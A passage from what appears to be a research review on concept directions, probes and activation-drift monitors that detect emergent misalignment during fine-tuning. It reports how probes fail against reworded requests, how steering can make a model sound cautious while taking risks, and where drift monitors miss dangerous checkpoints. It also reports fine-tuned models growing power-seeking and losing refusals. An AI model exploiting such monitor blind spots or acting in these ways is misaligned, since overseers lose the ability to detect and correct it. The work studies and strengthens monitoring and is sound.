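- Descriptions of risk-takers, such as a person who seeks thrills and adventure.
- Profiles built from the Big Five personality traits, such as an outgoing and imaginative person, with no mention of risk.

They measured behaviour with two psychology games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon to earn more at the risk of a loss. For self-report, they used a questionnaire about risky activities and a general personality test. They added the same direction at the same strength during the games and the tests, so the prompt could not explain why one kind of measure changed and the other didn't.

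For each direction, they compared the model's responses with the direction added and with it subtracted. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the differences that random directions produced, and required a result of more than 3.5 in the expected direction. The median effects were as follows:

| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (personality test) |
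| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions and personality profiles passed 31 of 40 tests of self-report and none of the 40 tests of behaviour. Steering with them made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. Directions from the models' own choices made them take more risks without making them describe themselves as risk-takers. Steering more strongly did not make any other family of directions change both self-report and behaviour.

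Only task instructions seemed to affect both, and much of that effect came from their wording. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to prefer large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and subtracted them from the steering vectors. The task-instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, which was no longer enough to pass, while the own-choice directions kept 74%. The subtraction may slightly understate the effect of the task instructions, because choosing a larger number is part of taking a risk in these games.

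The own-choice directions were not general risk directions either. A direction extracted from one game kept only 7% of its effect when used in the other. None of the nine methods found a direction that could accurately be called just "risk-taking", though several would have passed a test that used only one game or one questionnaire.

The directions for behaviour and self-report were nearly perpendicular. Combining one of each moved both behaviour and self-report as intended in 91% of cases, which is further evidence that extracted directions can be combined by addition. Reversing the self-report direction in the combination moved behaviour and self-report opposite ways in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it sound cautious while taking risks. The study covers one trait and single decisions, so the separation may be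 weaker for other traits or in longer tasks.

### Probes that respond to wording

Monitors can have the same problem. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) tested probes that distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but their accuracy fell sharply on malicious requests from other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

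They then trained a classifier on the text of the requests alone, without activations. For each word or short phrase in a request, it adds the natural logarithm of how many times as common the phrase is in malicious examples as in harmless ones. If "bomb" is 20 times as common in malicious requests and "recipe" half as common, the two words contribute 3.0 and −0.7. They add up to 2.3, which is evidence that the request is malicious. This method, naive Bayes, was 84 to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The test therefore could not show whether the probes did anything more than count words.

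The next experiment is stronger evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in malicious requests but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified most of these harmless requests as malicious, with accuracy between 8 and 37%. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%. Trigger words also affected the probes, which had a false positive rate of 40 to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

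When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a request was safe, the answers were correct at least 96% of the time, so the probes had failed to use information available to the models. One likely reason is that the harmless training examples came from general instruction datasets and rarely had the phrasing of the malicious ones, so training did not penalise a probe for relying on phrasing. Kramár and colleagues trained their monitor on harmless requests that look like attacks, which makes it less able to rely on phrasing.

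*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop, from an AUC of 1.0 to below 0.10, when the most predictive words were removed. The probes then did far worse than guessing, ranking most malicious prompts below harmless ones, so the remaining text must have shifted their scores in the wrong direction. The paper proposes training on pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent, which made probes considerably more robust in a small pilot study.

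### Controls for a direction's meaning

Each of the usual controls rules out a different explanation for a direction's success. A text-only baseline, such as naive Bayes on word counts, tests whether the words alone would have been enough. The researcher trains it on the same examples as the probe and tests both on the same new examples. If they score equally well, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. Testing both on data from a different source makes it harder for the probe to beat the baseline by accident. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this with 18 datasets of attacks and harmful requests, holding out each one in turn for testing.

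Comparing a concept direction with random directions of the same length tests whether any disturbance, or any direction in the activation space, would have worked. This test can be too easy to pass, because activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions and a random vector in 4,096 dimensions mostly points elsewhere. The random vector may have no effect simply because the model hardly uses that part of the space.

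Shuffled labels give a stricter comparison. The researcher keeps the prompts, assigns the positive and negative labels at random, and extracts a new direction. Ten prompts on each side allow 184,756 possible assignments, enough to show what the method finds when the labels don't follow a concept. If one shuffled direction in ten separates new prompts as well as the real one does, the real one's success may be due to chance. For probes, the comparison is informative only on new prompts, because a linear probe with 200 training prompts and 4,096 coordinates can almost always fit even random labels perfectly. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a related check in 2019, which compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones.

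Kocielnik and colleagues shuffled labels for a different purpose. They tested whether directions that change behaviour and directions that change self-report form two separate groups. The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.41 higher within the groups than between them, and random regroupings of the same directions did not produce a gap that large.

Shuffling can't expose a confound. If all the honest prompts are also longer, shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well as with honesty, so the real direction still outperforms the shuffled ones. Researchers can extract a direction for a suspected confound and remove it from the real direction, using the same formula that removes a direction from an activation. In the earlier worked example, accidental differences in prompt length turned the direction into (0.905, −0.302, 0.302). Removing the length direction, (0, 0, 1),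 and scaling the result to length 1 gives back (0.949, −0.316, 0), the direction without the error. This corrects only for confounds the researcher thought of, and it can remove part of the concept if the concept and the confound overlap.

### When usefulness is enough

Many defenders of these methods would say that a direction can be useful even if its name is wrong. A developer can measure how many attacks a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises on real traffic without knowing what its direction represents. Even a probe that mostly detects trigger words can be a first filter that takes little compute, if a language model checks the cases it flags. Hewitt's advice to rely on strong evaluations is close to this view. People still disagree about how far to trust a direction outside the conditions in which it was tested.

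Those conditions matter most when someone is trying to defeat the monitor. A probe that relies on phrasing may have a low error rate on ordinary traffic but miss an attacker who rewords the request. Validation also has to measure the behaviour the developer cares about. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, a developer who checked a "caution" direction by asking the model how cautious it was could have found a large effect while the model's gambling stayed the same.

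The defence fails when nobody can check the behaviour, for example when a model answers a question its developers can't. If the honesty score is then the only evidence of a lie, it is useful only if the direction represents honesty.

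## Detecting shifts with directions taken from the original model

To look for changes that behavioural tests might miss, a developer can extract concept directions from the original model and keep them fixed during fine-tuning. The developer then records how far the average activation on a set of neutral prompts moves along each direction from checkpoint to checkpoint. The model doesn't need to write answers, so nobody has to grade them.

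### Measuring drift along a fixed direction

Let m₀ be the original model's average activation over the prompts, at one layer and one token position, and let mₖ be the average at checkpoint k. The drift along a direction d is

Δs = mₖ · d − m₀ · d = (mₖ − m₀) · d

In the worked example, d = (0.949, −0.316, 0). Suppose fine-tuning moves the average activation from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 4). Its score falls from 1.58 to 0.63, so the drift is −0.95. If d represents honesty, the model may have become less honest. The average activation moved by (−1, 0, 3), a distance of 3.16. Most of that movement is along the third axis, where d is zero, so the drift does not include that part. Measuring more directions helps, but even seven cover very little of a space with 4,096 dimensions.

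Opposite changes on different prompts can also cancel out in the average, and a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain trigger might not drift at all on prompts without it.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models whose activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80. To compare drift across models, they divide it by the length of m₀. In the example, that length is 2.45, so the relative drift is −0.39.

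### Why a direction from before training can register the change

The proposal draws heavily on persona vectors, the directions for character traits that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and also used for preventative steering. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model turns a short description of a trait into contrasting system prompts, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the responses to those contrasting prompts. Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to find training examples likely to change the model's character, by measuring how far each example's activations differ from the original model's along a persona vector.

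*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later found, as expected, that data written for an evil character moved activations further along the "evil" vector than incorrect advice did, and also made the fine-tuned model express the trait more strongly.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that a direction taken from the original model can detect later changes because fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If the original model already has a persona direction v, and b = αv, then fine-tuning does the same thing as steering with v, and the drift along v is exactly α. Shifting the whole persona may also be an easier way to fit the training data than learning a narrow new behaviour, which would explain why the misbehaviour spreads to other subjects.

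Nadaf (2026) tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same responses twice, after an instruction that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. The main directions of difference between the two readings were similar across four unrelated subjects.

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data then made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout training, none of the answers were misaligned, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the directions contributed to the misalignment, although it comes from one model. Removing them also stopped the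 model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

Other training methods may not shift a model along the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and compared the model's drift with a direction that separates misaligned from aligned responses. With low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and at rank 1 the drift had a cosine of +0.17 with the direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3% and a cosine of −0.10. The sign of the cosine matched the behaviour in both cases, but nearly all of the drift was in other directions.

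One direction may also not be enough. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a misaligned model's own persona direction from its activations, misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%, so about half of them didn't depend on that direction.

### A monitor with seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they used five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the mean activations under the two sets of prompts, taken at the last token of the input. They extracted the directions only from the original model, at a layer where steering had a strong effect and the text stayed coherent.

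They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Each run used LoRA and 1,000 training examples. Every ten training steps, they measured the drift on 115 prompts that didn't mention the traits. Most were ordinary technical, ethical, emotional or casual questions, such as how a neural network learns. Fifteen were adversarial, such as a demand that the model simply agree.

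To find out which checkpoints were dangerous, they also asked each one 72 open-ended questions from the research that discovered emergent misalignment. GPT-4o scored the answers, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers were misaligned. If all 72 were scorable, that meant at least five misaligned answers, so a single answer could change the label of a checkpoint near the threshold.

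Nghiem and colleagues used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests that the model fulfils. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts checkpoints by a series of thresholds. The monitor raises a flag when the predicted share exceeds 6%.

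The test used three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences were meant to cause misalignment but never pushed these models past the 6% limit, so they served as a harmless comparison. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUC was 0.989. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o about which of the 36 final checkpoints were dangerous.

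Nghiem and colleagues compared this monitor with others that used different measurements or a different prediction method:

| Measurement | Prediction method | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Linear regression | 16.6 | 21.1 | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear regression | 3.7 | 25.5 | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7 | 8.4 | 0.932 |
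| Top seven principal components of the drift | Linear regression | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.957 |
| Length of the whole drift | Random forest | 24.0 | 2.0 | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0 | 15.9 | 0.763 |

The "evil" direction caught nearly all of the dangerous checkpoints, but with linear regression it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. A random forest reduced the false alarms but missed more dangerous checkpoints. This direction was measured on only 20 prompts, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Training loss, which developers already record, was close to useless.

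The prediction method matters almost as much as the directions. With linear regression, the seven traits did no better than the "evil" vector. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, performed about as well as the random forest on the calibration data, but it flagged 11.6% of the safe test checkpoints, compared with 2.0% for the random forest.

The seven safety-related directions contain information that arbitrary ones lack, so their advantage over a single direction doesn't come only from measuring more of the drift. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by extracting directions for seven concepts with no obvious link to safety, including humour, formality and verbosity. With the same kind of random forest, these directions missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

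A direction may not measure the trait it is named after. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together gave the same results as all seven traits, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. The rankings of the traits by importance were also almost uncorrelated between models. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat the seven traits as a joint coordinate system and don't claim that each is a separate test of behaviour. A fall in the honesty score is a reason to test the model, but it doesn't show that the model has started to lie.

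### The main axis of drift

Most of the drift at the end of the 48 calibration runs was along a single axis, which explained 78.6% of the variance in a PCA of the seven drifts. Movement along this axis mainly meant lower scores for harmlessness and helpfulness and a higher score for power-seeking. The axis hardly changed when Nghiem and colleagues left out any one of the four datasets (its cosine with the original axis was at least 0.989).

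Overlap between the trait directions could produce an axis like this. The cosines between them reach 0.66 in Gemma, so a movement of 1 along one direction can change another trait's score by 0.66. In the extreme case of seven identical directions, a single axis would explain all of the variance, whatever the training had done. Nghiem and colleagues checked this in three ways:

- They ran PCA on the raw activations, without using the traits. The first axis explained between 37% and 78% of the variance, depending on the model. With random drift of the same length, it explained at most 24% in 95% of trials, even in the model with the highest figure.
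- They applied whitening, a transformation that cancels the overlap between directions. The first axis still explained 67% to 98% of the variance within each model, and 56.9% across all four.
- They replaced each run's drift with a random vector of the same length and measured it along the same seven traits. In 95% of trials, the first axis explained no more than 54.5% of the variance, compared with 78.6% for the real drift.

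The overlap evidently inflates the headline figure, since random drift alone can produce an axis that explains over half the variance. But fine-tuning does tend to move these models in a common direction.

Harmless training also moves models along the main axis. In Llama and Gemma, the drift from training on mathematics pointed in almost the same direction as the drift from bad medical advice, differing only in size. A monitor that used only the distance moved along the main axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, because models that move the same distance can differ widely in how often they give misaligned answers. Two Llama runs had both moved about 0.49 along the axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Measuring the other traits can help separate such cases, because even a drift with a cosine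 of 0.98 with the main axis has an off-axis component a fifth of its total length.

Long training makes the size of a shift even less reliable. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions. The models stayed below the 6% limit, but a monitor based on distance alone flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers fixed this by giving the monitor the number of training steps and adding a long harmless run to the calibration data. The new version flagged no Alpaca checkpoints in three of the models and 2.8% in Gemma. It also flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

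### Harmful and harmless training on the same subject

A stricter test keeps the prompts the same and changes only the answers. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of answers that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then fine-tuned each model three times on the reckless answers and three times on the safe ones. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers at the end of training, in per cent, alongside the random forest's prediction:

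| Model | Reckless: observed | Reckless: predicted | Safe: observed | Safe: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 26.4 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama | 22.2 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 21.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as training on the reckless answers in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% and 39% as high. This comparison is the best evidence that the monitor responds to harmful content and not just to training in general, although the two sets of answers may also differ in style. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints. The four it missed were all close to the 6% limit.

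An independent experiment gave less favourable results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied Nghiem and colleagues' published code to Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. In Qwen, fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking score, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. A developer who compared the model trained on harmful answers only with the original would have wrongly attributed the entire shift to the bad advice.

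Kaplan concludes that the scores are sensitive but not specific, and recommends comparing each suspect model with one trained on matched harmless data. Nghiem and colleagues' random forest is less exposed to this problem, because its calibration data include examples of harmless training and it uses the pattern of all seven scores. Some of the drift after training on correct advice may also have been a real loss of safety. The training didn't make Qwen more self-interested, but with reasoning switched off, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points.

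Scores also depend on the random seed used in training. When Kaplan repeated the fully harmful run with a different seed, some scores changed by about a fifth of the full effect of the harmful data. Resampling the test prompts changed them by only 1 to 3%. Error bars based only on the choice of prompts would therefore make the measurement look much more precise than it is.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports a sharper separation using sparse autoencoder features and no labelled examples. The method detected harmful training data with an AUC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the data was harmful, whereas checking the model's outputs detected nothing when the harmful share was below 7.5%. On harmless data the method's AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. But the harmless data consisted of persona examples and random tokens, which are easier to distinguish from harmful data than safe answers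 to the same questions would be. Parekh also used prompts on the subject of the training data, so a developer would have to know which subject to test.

### Where the monitor fails

The monitor gives little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, four were first flagged before the model crossed the 6% limit, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so a flag is a good reason to test the model. The monitor's main use is to save developers from running behavioural tests at every checkpoint. But calibrating it required those tests at 624 checkpoints, so it saves work only if the developer uses it many times.

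A threshold set using LoRA runs is too high for fully fine-tuned models. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA runs to fully fine-tuned versions of the same models, the monitors missed more than 21% of the dangerous checkpoints. They still ranked checkpoints fairly well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but underestimated how misaligned the models were. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the random forest's misses from 21.7% to 8.9%, but a developer would need test results from fully fine-tuned models to know to do this. Even rewording the prompts used to extract the directions raised the misses from 1.8% to 8.8%, although the AUC barely changed.

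The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. This would make sense if drift is measured from the misaligned starting point, because it is then zero at the start, however badly the model behaves. After recalibration, the monitor flagged every checkpoint, including the safe ones, with the danger limit anywhere from 5% to 15%.

The monitor transferred unevenly to new models. Nghiem and colleagues tested it on two 14-billion-parameter models that were not used to calibrate it. On Microsoft's Phi-4, it detected every dangerous checkpoint and flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though the calibration had included a smaller Qwen 2.5 model. Linear regression missed 34.5% of them, and a random forest calibrated on Qwen 2.5 14B itself missed 16.4%.

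The monitor also depends on having dangerous examples in its calibration data. All of the dangerous checkpoints in the main test came from training on harmful advice, which resembles the bad medical advice in that data. Nghiem and colleagues tested how much this mattered by leaving all harmful advice out of the calibration data and adding the other datasets, including extreme sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints from advice training. When they also left out extreme sports, it missed 68.0%.

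This failure occurs partly because a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict more misalignment than that data contains. With advice and extreme sports left out, the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma contained no checkpoint above 6% misalignment, so their monitors could not have flagged any checkpoint. Mistral's data included 65 dangerous checkpoints from other subjects, and its monitor missed only 1.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The calibration examples apparently don't have to match the subject of the new training, but the developer has to deliberately train some dangerous models.

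### When drift and behaviour disagree

Kaplan also found a case in which the drift was more informative than the model's answers. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, or answer directly. Kaplan asked it questions about whether it would take more resources, access or autonomy than a task needs, and compared each harmful model with the one trained only on correct advice:

| Share of harmful training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
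|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking drift (% of the full shift) | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful data looked normal, but its power-seeking score had already made most of its shift, and its behaviour with reasoning off had changed just as much. Similarly, it gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

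The drift reading comes from the prompt, before the model reasons, so it is a poor guide to what the model will say after reasoning. It is more relevant to a deployment that shortens reasoning or switches it off to save money. An outside tester who can't see the activations could have found the same problem by testing the model with reasoning off.

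## Other ways to measure what fine-tuning changed

A fixed direction can miss changes in two ways. If fine-tuning rotates the way a model represents honesty, the old direction no longer measures honesty. And if fine-tuning changes something for which nobody extracted a direction, the scores may not change. One remedy is to extract each concept's direction again from the fine-tuned model and compare it with the original. An alternative is to compare the two models' activations as a whole and name the concepts afterwards, if at all.

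### Extracting each concept again

The argument for re-extraction is that contrastive prompts keep their meaning when the model changes. A request for help building a bomb is still harmful after fine-tuning, even if the model now represents harm differently. A researcher can therefore run the same harmful and harmless prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and check whether the fine-tuned model still separates the two sets.

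In July 2026, Elcock and colleagues did this and compared the results with changes in behaviour. They trained four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. All four had already been through alignment training. They compared supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. They tested the models before and after training on 15 dimensions of alignment in six groups: safety, factuality, stability of opinions, social harm, controllability (which includes corrigibility and power-seeking) and following instructions.

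These scores shifted by an average of 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 after reinforcement learning. Individual changes after supervised fine-tuning ranged from −26 to +18 points, with the largest effects in safety and controllability. Using a margin of five points, Elcock and colleagues counted 18 clear shifts among the 60 combinations of model and dimension after supervised fine-tuning, and three after reinforcement learning, all in Llama 3.1 8B.

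Some of this gap may come from the training settings, since the supervised runs used learning rates two to four times as high and took about twice as many steps. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one run, so the random seed could account for some of the smaller differences. A further experiment on two of the models added a penalty to supervised fine-tuning for moving the next-word probabilities away from those of the original model. The penalty cut the average shift from 4.68 points to 2.29, but it undid improvements as well as damage.

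To look inside the models, Elcock and colleagues used seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each one they chose the layer that best separated held-out positive and negative prompts, then calculated a separation ratio:

ratio = ‖μ₊′ − μ₋′‖ / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The primed means come from the fine-tuned model and the others from the original. In the worked example, the original difference of means was (3, −1, 0), which has length 3.16. If fine-tuning shrinks it to (1.5, −0.5, 0), the ratio is 0.5, so the two group means are half as far apart as before.

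Supervised fine-tuning compressed several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, but left stereotyping and coordination fairly stable. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the distances. The compression could be modest. In one Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with a stronger one.

Across the trained models, the change in separation correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts:

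| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

This is the best evidence for re-extraction because it links an internal measurement to the models' behavior across a range of traits. However, the widths of the intervals imply only about 20 data points per concept. Those points come from four starting models, so they are not independent, and the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

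### What the separation ratio misses

The negative correlations for power-seeking and sycophancy are hard to explain. For both, a smaller separation went with a change in behaviour opposite in sign to the change for refusal. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the extracted direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural score may be reversed. The first suggestion can't be right, because the ratio compares lengths, and swapping the positive and negative prompts doesn't change those lengths.

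Alternatively, compression may have no fixed effect on behaviour. Many of the tests were questions with two options, and a model that can no longer distinguish the options will tend to choose each about half the time. This would look like a rise in power-seeking if the original model chose the power-seeking answer 20% of the time, and like a fall if it chose it 80% of the time. A developer would therefore need to test how compression affects behaviour for each concept before using the ratio as a warning.

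The distance between a model's activations and the original model's is a poor measure of how badly the model behaves. In some supervised runs, sycophancy got worse early in training and then partly returned to its original level, while the activations kept moving further away. Elcock and colleagues think the early updates interfere with many features at once and the later ones are more specific to the task.

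The ratio's most serious limitation is that it measures compression but not rotation. Suppose fine-tuning changes the difference of means from (3, −1, 0) to (1, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 3.16, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the concept appears untouched. But the vectors are perpendicular, so a frozen probe along the old direction could no longer separate the groups. The ratio also falls if fine-tuning shortens all activations, even if the groups remain just as easy to tell apart.

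Concept directions can rotate under reinforcement learning. In August 2026, *Beyond Fixed Directions* compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained on school mathematics with GRPO, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of roughly matched length. At each of the 28 layers, the study computed a direction for each model as the difference between its mean activations on the two sets, then measured the cosine between the two models' directions. The cosine averaged 0.453, or an angle of about 63 degrees. The directions were close in the earliest layers and furthest apart around layer 15, where the cosine was about 0.17.

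Yet the two groups remained almost perfectly separable, with a best AUC of 1.00 both before and after training, as long as the probe came from the model it was tested on. Training had preserved the information and changed where to look for it. This fits with Elcock and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning preserves separation, since a difference of means can keep its length while it turns. (Researchers have also measured rotation in distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers.)

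The study is small, and a classifier that used only word frequencies separated the same prompts with an AUC of 0.991. The direction may therefore mostly distinguish mathematical vocabulary from trivia vocabulary and have little to do with reasoning. It still rotated, but directions for other concepts might rotate less. The second model was not trained for the study, so other differences between the two models could also have contributed to the rotation.

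Anyone who re-extracts a concept should therefore report the cosine between the old and new directions next to the separation ratio. Both come from the same four averages, so this requires no extra measurements.

### Measuring change without naming a concept

Re-extraction still requires a list of concepts and a set of contrastive prompts for each, but a developer can't list everything that might go wrong. A measure that compares all of the activations needs no labels and could respond to a change that nobody had thought to look for.

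Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes a measure of drift based on the distances between prompts' activations. The method runs a set of prompts through the original model and calculates the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the activations of every pair, so 50 prompts give 1,225 distances. It then does the same with the fine-tuned model, ranks each list of distances from smallest to largest, and calculates the correlation ρ between the ranks. The drift is 1 − ρ.

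For example, suppose three prompts have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 in the original model, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 in the fine-tuned one. The ranks change from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 2, so the correlation is 0.5 and the drift is 0.5. Doubling every distance would not change the ranks or the drift.

Raju compared this score with two standard measures of similarity. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is also based on how prompts relate to each other, but its result is dominated by the few directions in which activations vary most. Procrustes distance rotates one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. Raju tested 23 pairs of models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nearly all the pairs, one model was an instruction-tuned version of the other. The average drift was 25.1% by Raju's measure, 12.9% by CKA and about 15% by Procrustes. The gap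 between Raju's measure and CKA was widest for Llama 3.2 1B, where they gave 34.9% and 6.7%.

Raju treats the higher figures as a sign of greater sensitivity, but the three measures have different scales, so a larger number doesn't show that a measure detects more. Drift can also be about as high without instruction tuning. One of the 23 pairs consists of two Pythia models, one of which was trained on data with duplicate documents removed. Its drift was 10.6%, close to the 10.9% for a Qwen2 model before and after instruction tuning.

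The three measures differ much less on tests that don't depend on scale. When Raju added random noise to 26 models, the drift scores predicted the resulting loss of accuracy almost equally well, with correlations of 0.927 for the new measure, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. The AUCs for detecting artificial LoRA-style changes were 0.990, 0.987 and 0.988 respectively. Procrustes raised false alarms in 44% of cases where accuracy had hardly changed, compared with 7.3% for each of the other two. The paper also gives figures of 38.7% and 6.5% for what seems to be the same test. A higher threshold would presumably remove many of the Procrustes false alarms.

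The drift score also can't detect rotation. Raju says that it detects rotations of the whole space, which CKA and Procrustes miss. That is true of a related score, which splits one model's coordinates into random halves and checks whether both give the same distances. But the drift score uses ordinary cosine distances, which don't change when all the activations are rotated together. A rotation that made every frozen probe useless would therefore score zero on all three measures.

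Raju also claims that stable distances predict whether a model can be steered. A version of the measure that uses labels correlated with steerability at 0.89 to 0.97, but these tests used sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector and don't write text. The tests steered by moving that vector along a probe's direction, and measured the effect by how far the probe's accuracy fell. The version without labels had a correlation of only about 0.10 on a standard set of film reviews, so a drift score is little help in predicting whether a steering vector will still work after fine-tuning.

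Measures of overall change may also be too coarse for safety monitoring. In tests of the seven-trait monitor, measuring the length of the whole drift missed far more of the dangerous checkpoints than measuring the seven traits did.

### Watching the directions a model doesn't use

In *Zero-Direction Probing*, Pandey (2025) suggests looking for change along directions that the original model's activations don't use. Over a given set of prompts, a layer's activations may all have zero projection onto some directions. If a fine-tuned model produces activations along one of these directions on the same prompts, the model must have changed, and the original has no variation along that direction that could mask the change.

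The leakage ratio is the squared length of the activations along the unused directions divided by their total squared length. Suppose two prompts give activations of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) in the original model, which leaves the third axis unused. If fine-tuning changes the first to (2, 1, 1) and leaves the second the same, the leakage ratio is 1/16, or 0.0625.

The proposal is purely theoretical. Pandey derives alarm thresholds by assuming that the activations behave like random noise, and doesn't test them on a language model. Pandey also overstates one of the theorems, concluding that any leakage means the activations have changed to some extent in every direction, although in the example they changed only along the third axis.

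A practical obstacle is that, with enough varied prompts, real activations probably vary at least slightly in every direction, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which variation counts as zero. A more basic problem is that harmful fine-tuning can reuse directions the model already has, as Nadaf found for emergent misalignment, and such a shift could cause no leakage at all.

### Finding out what an unnamed shift means

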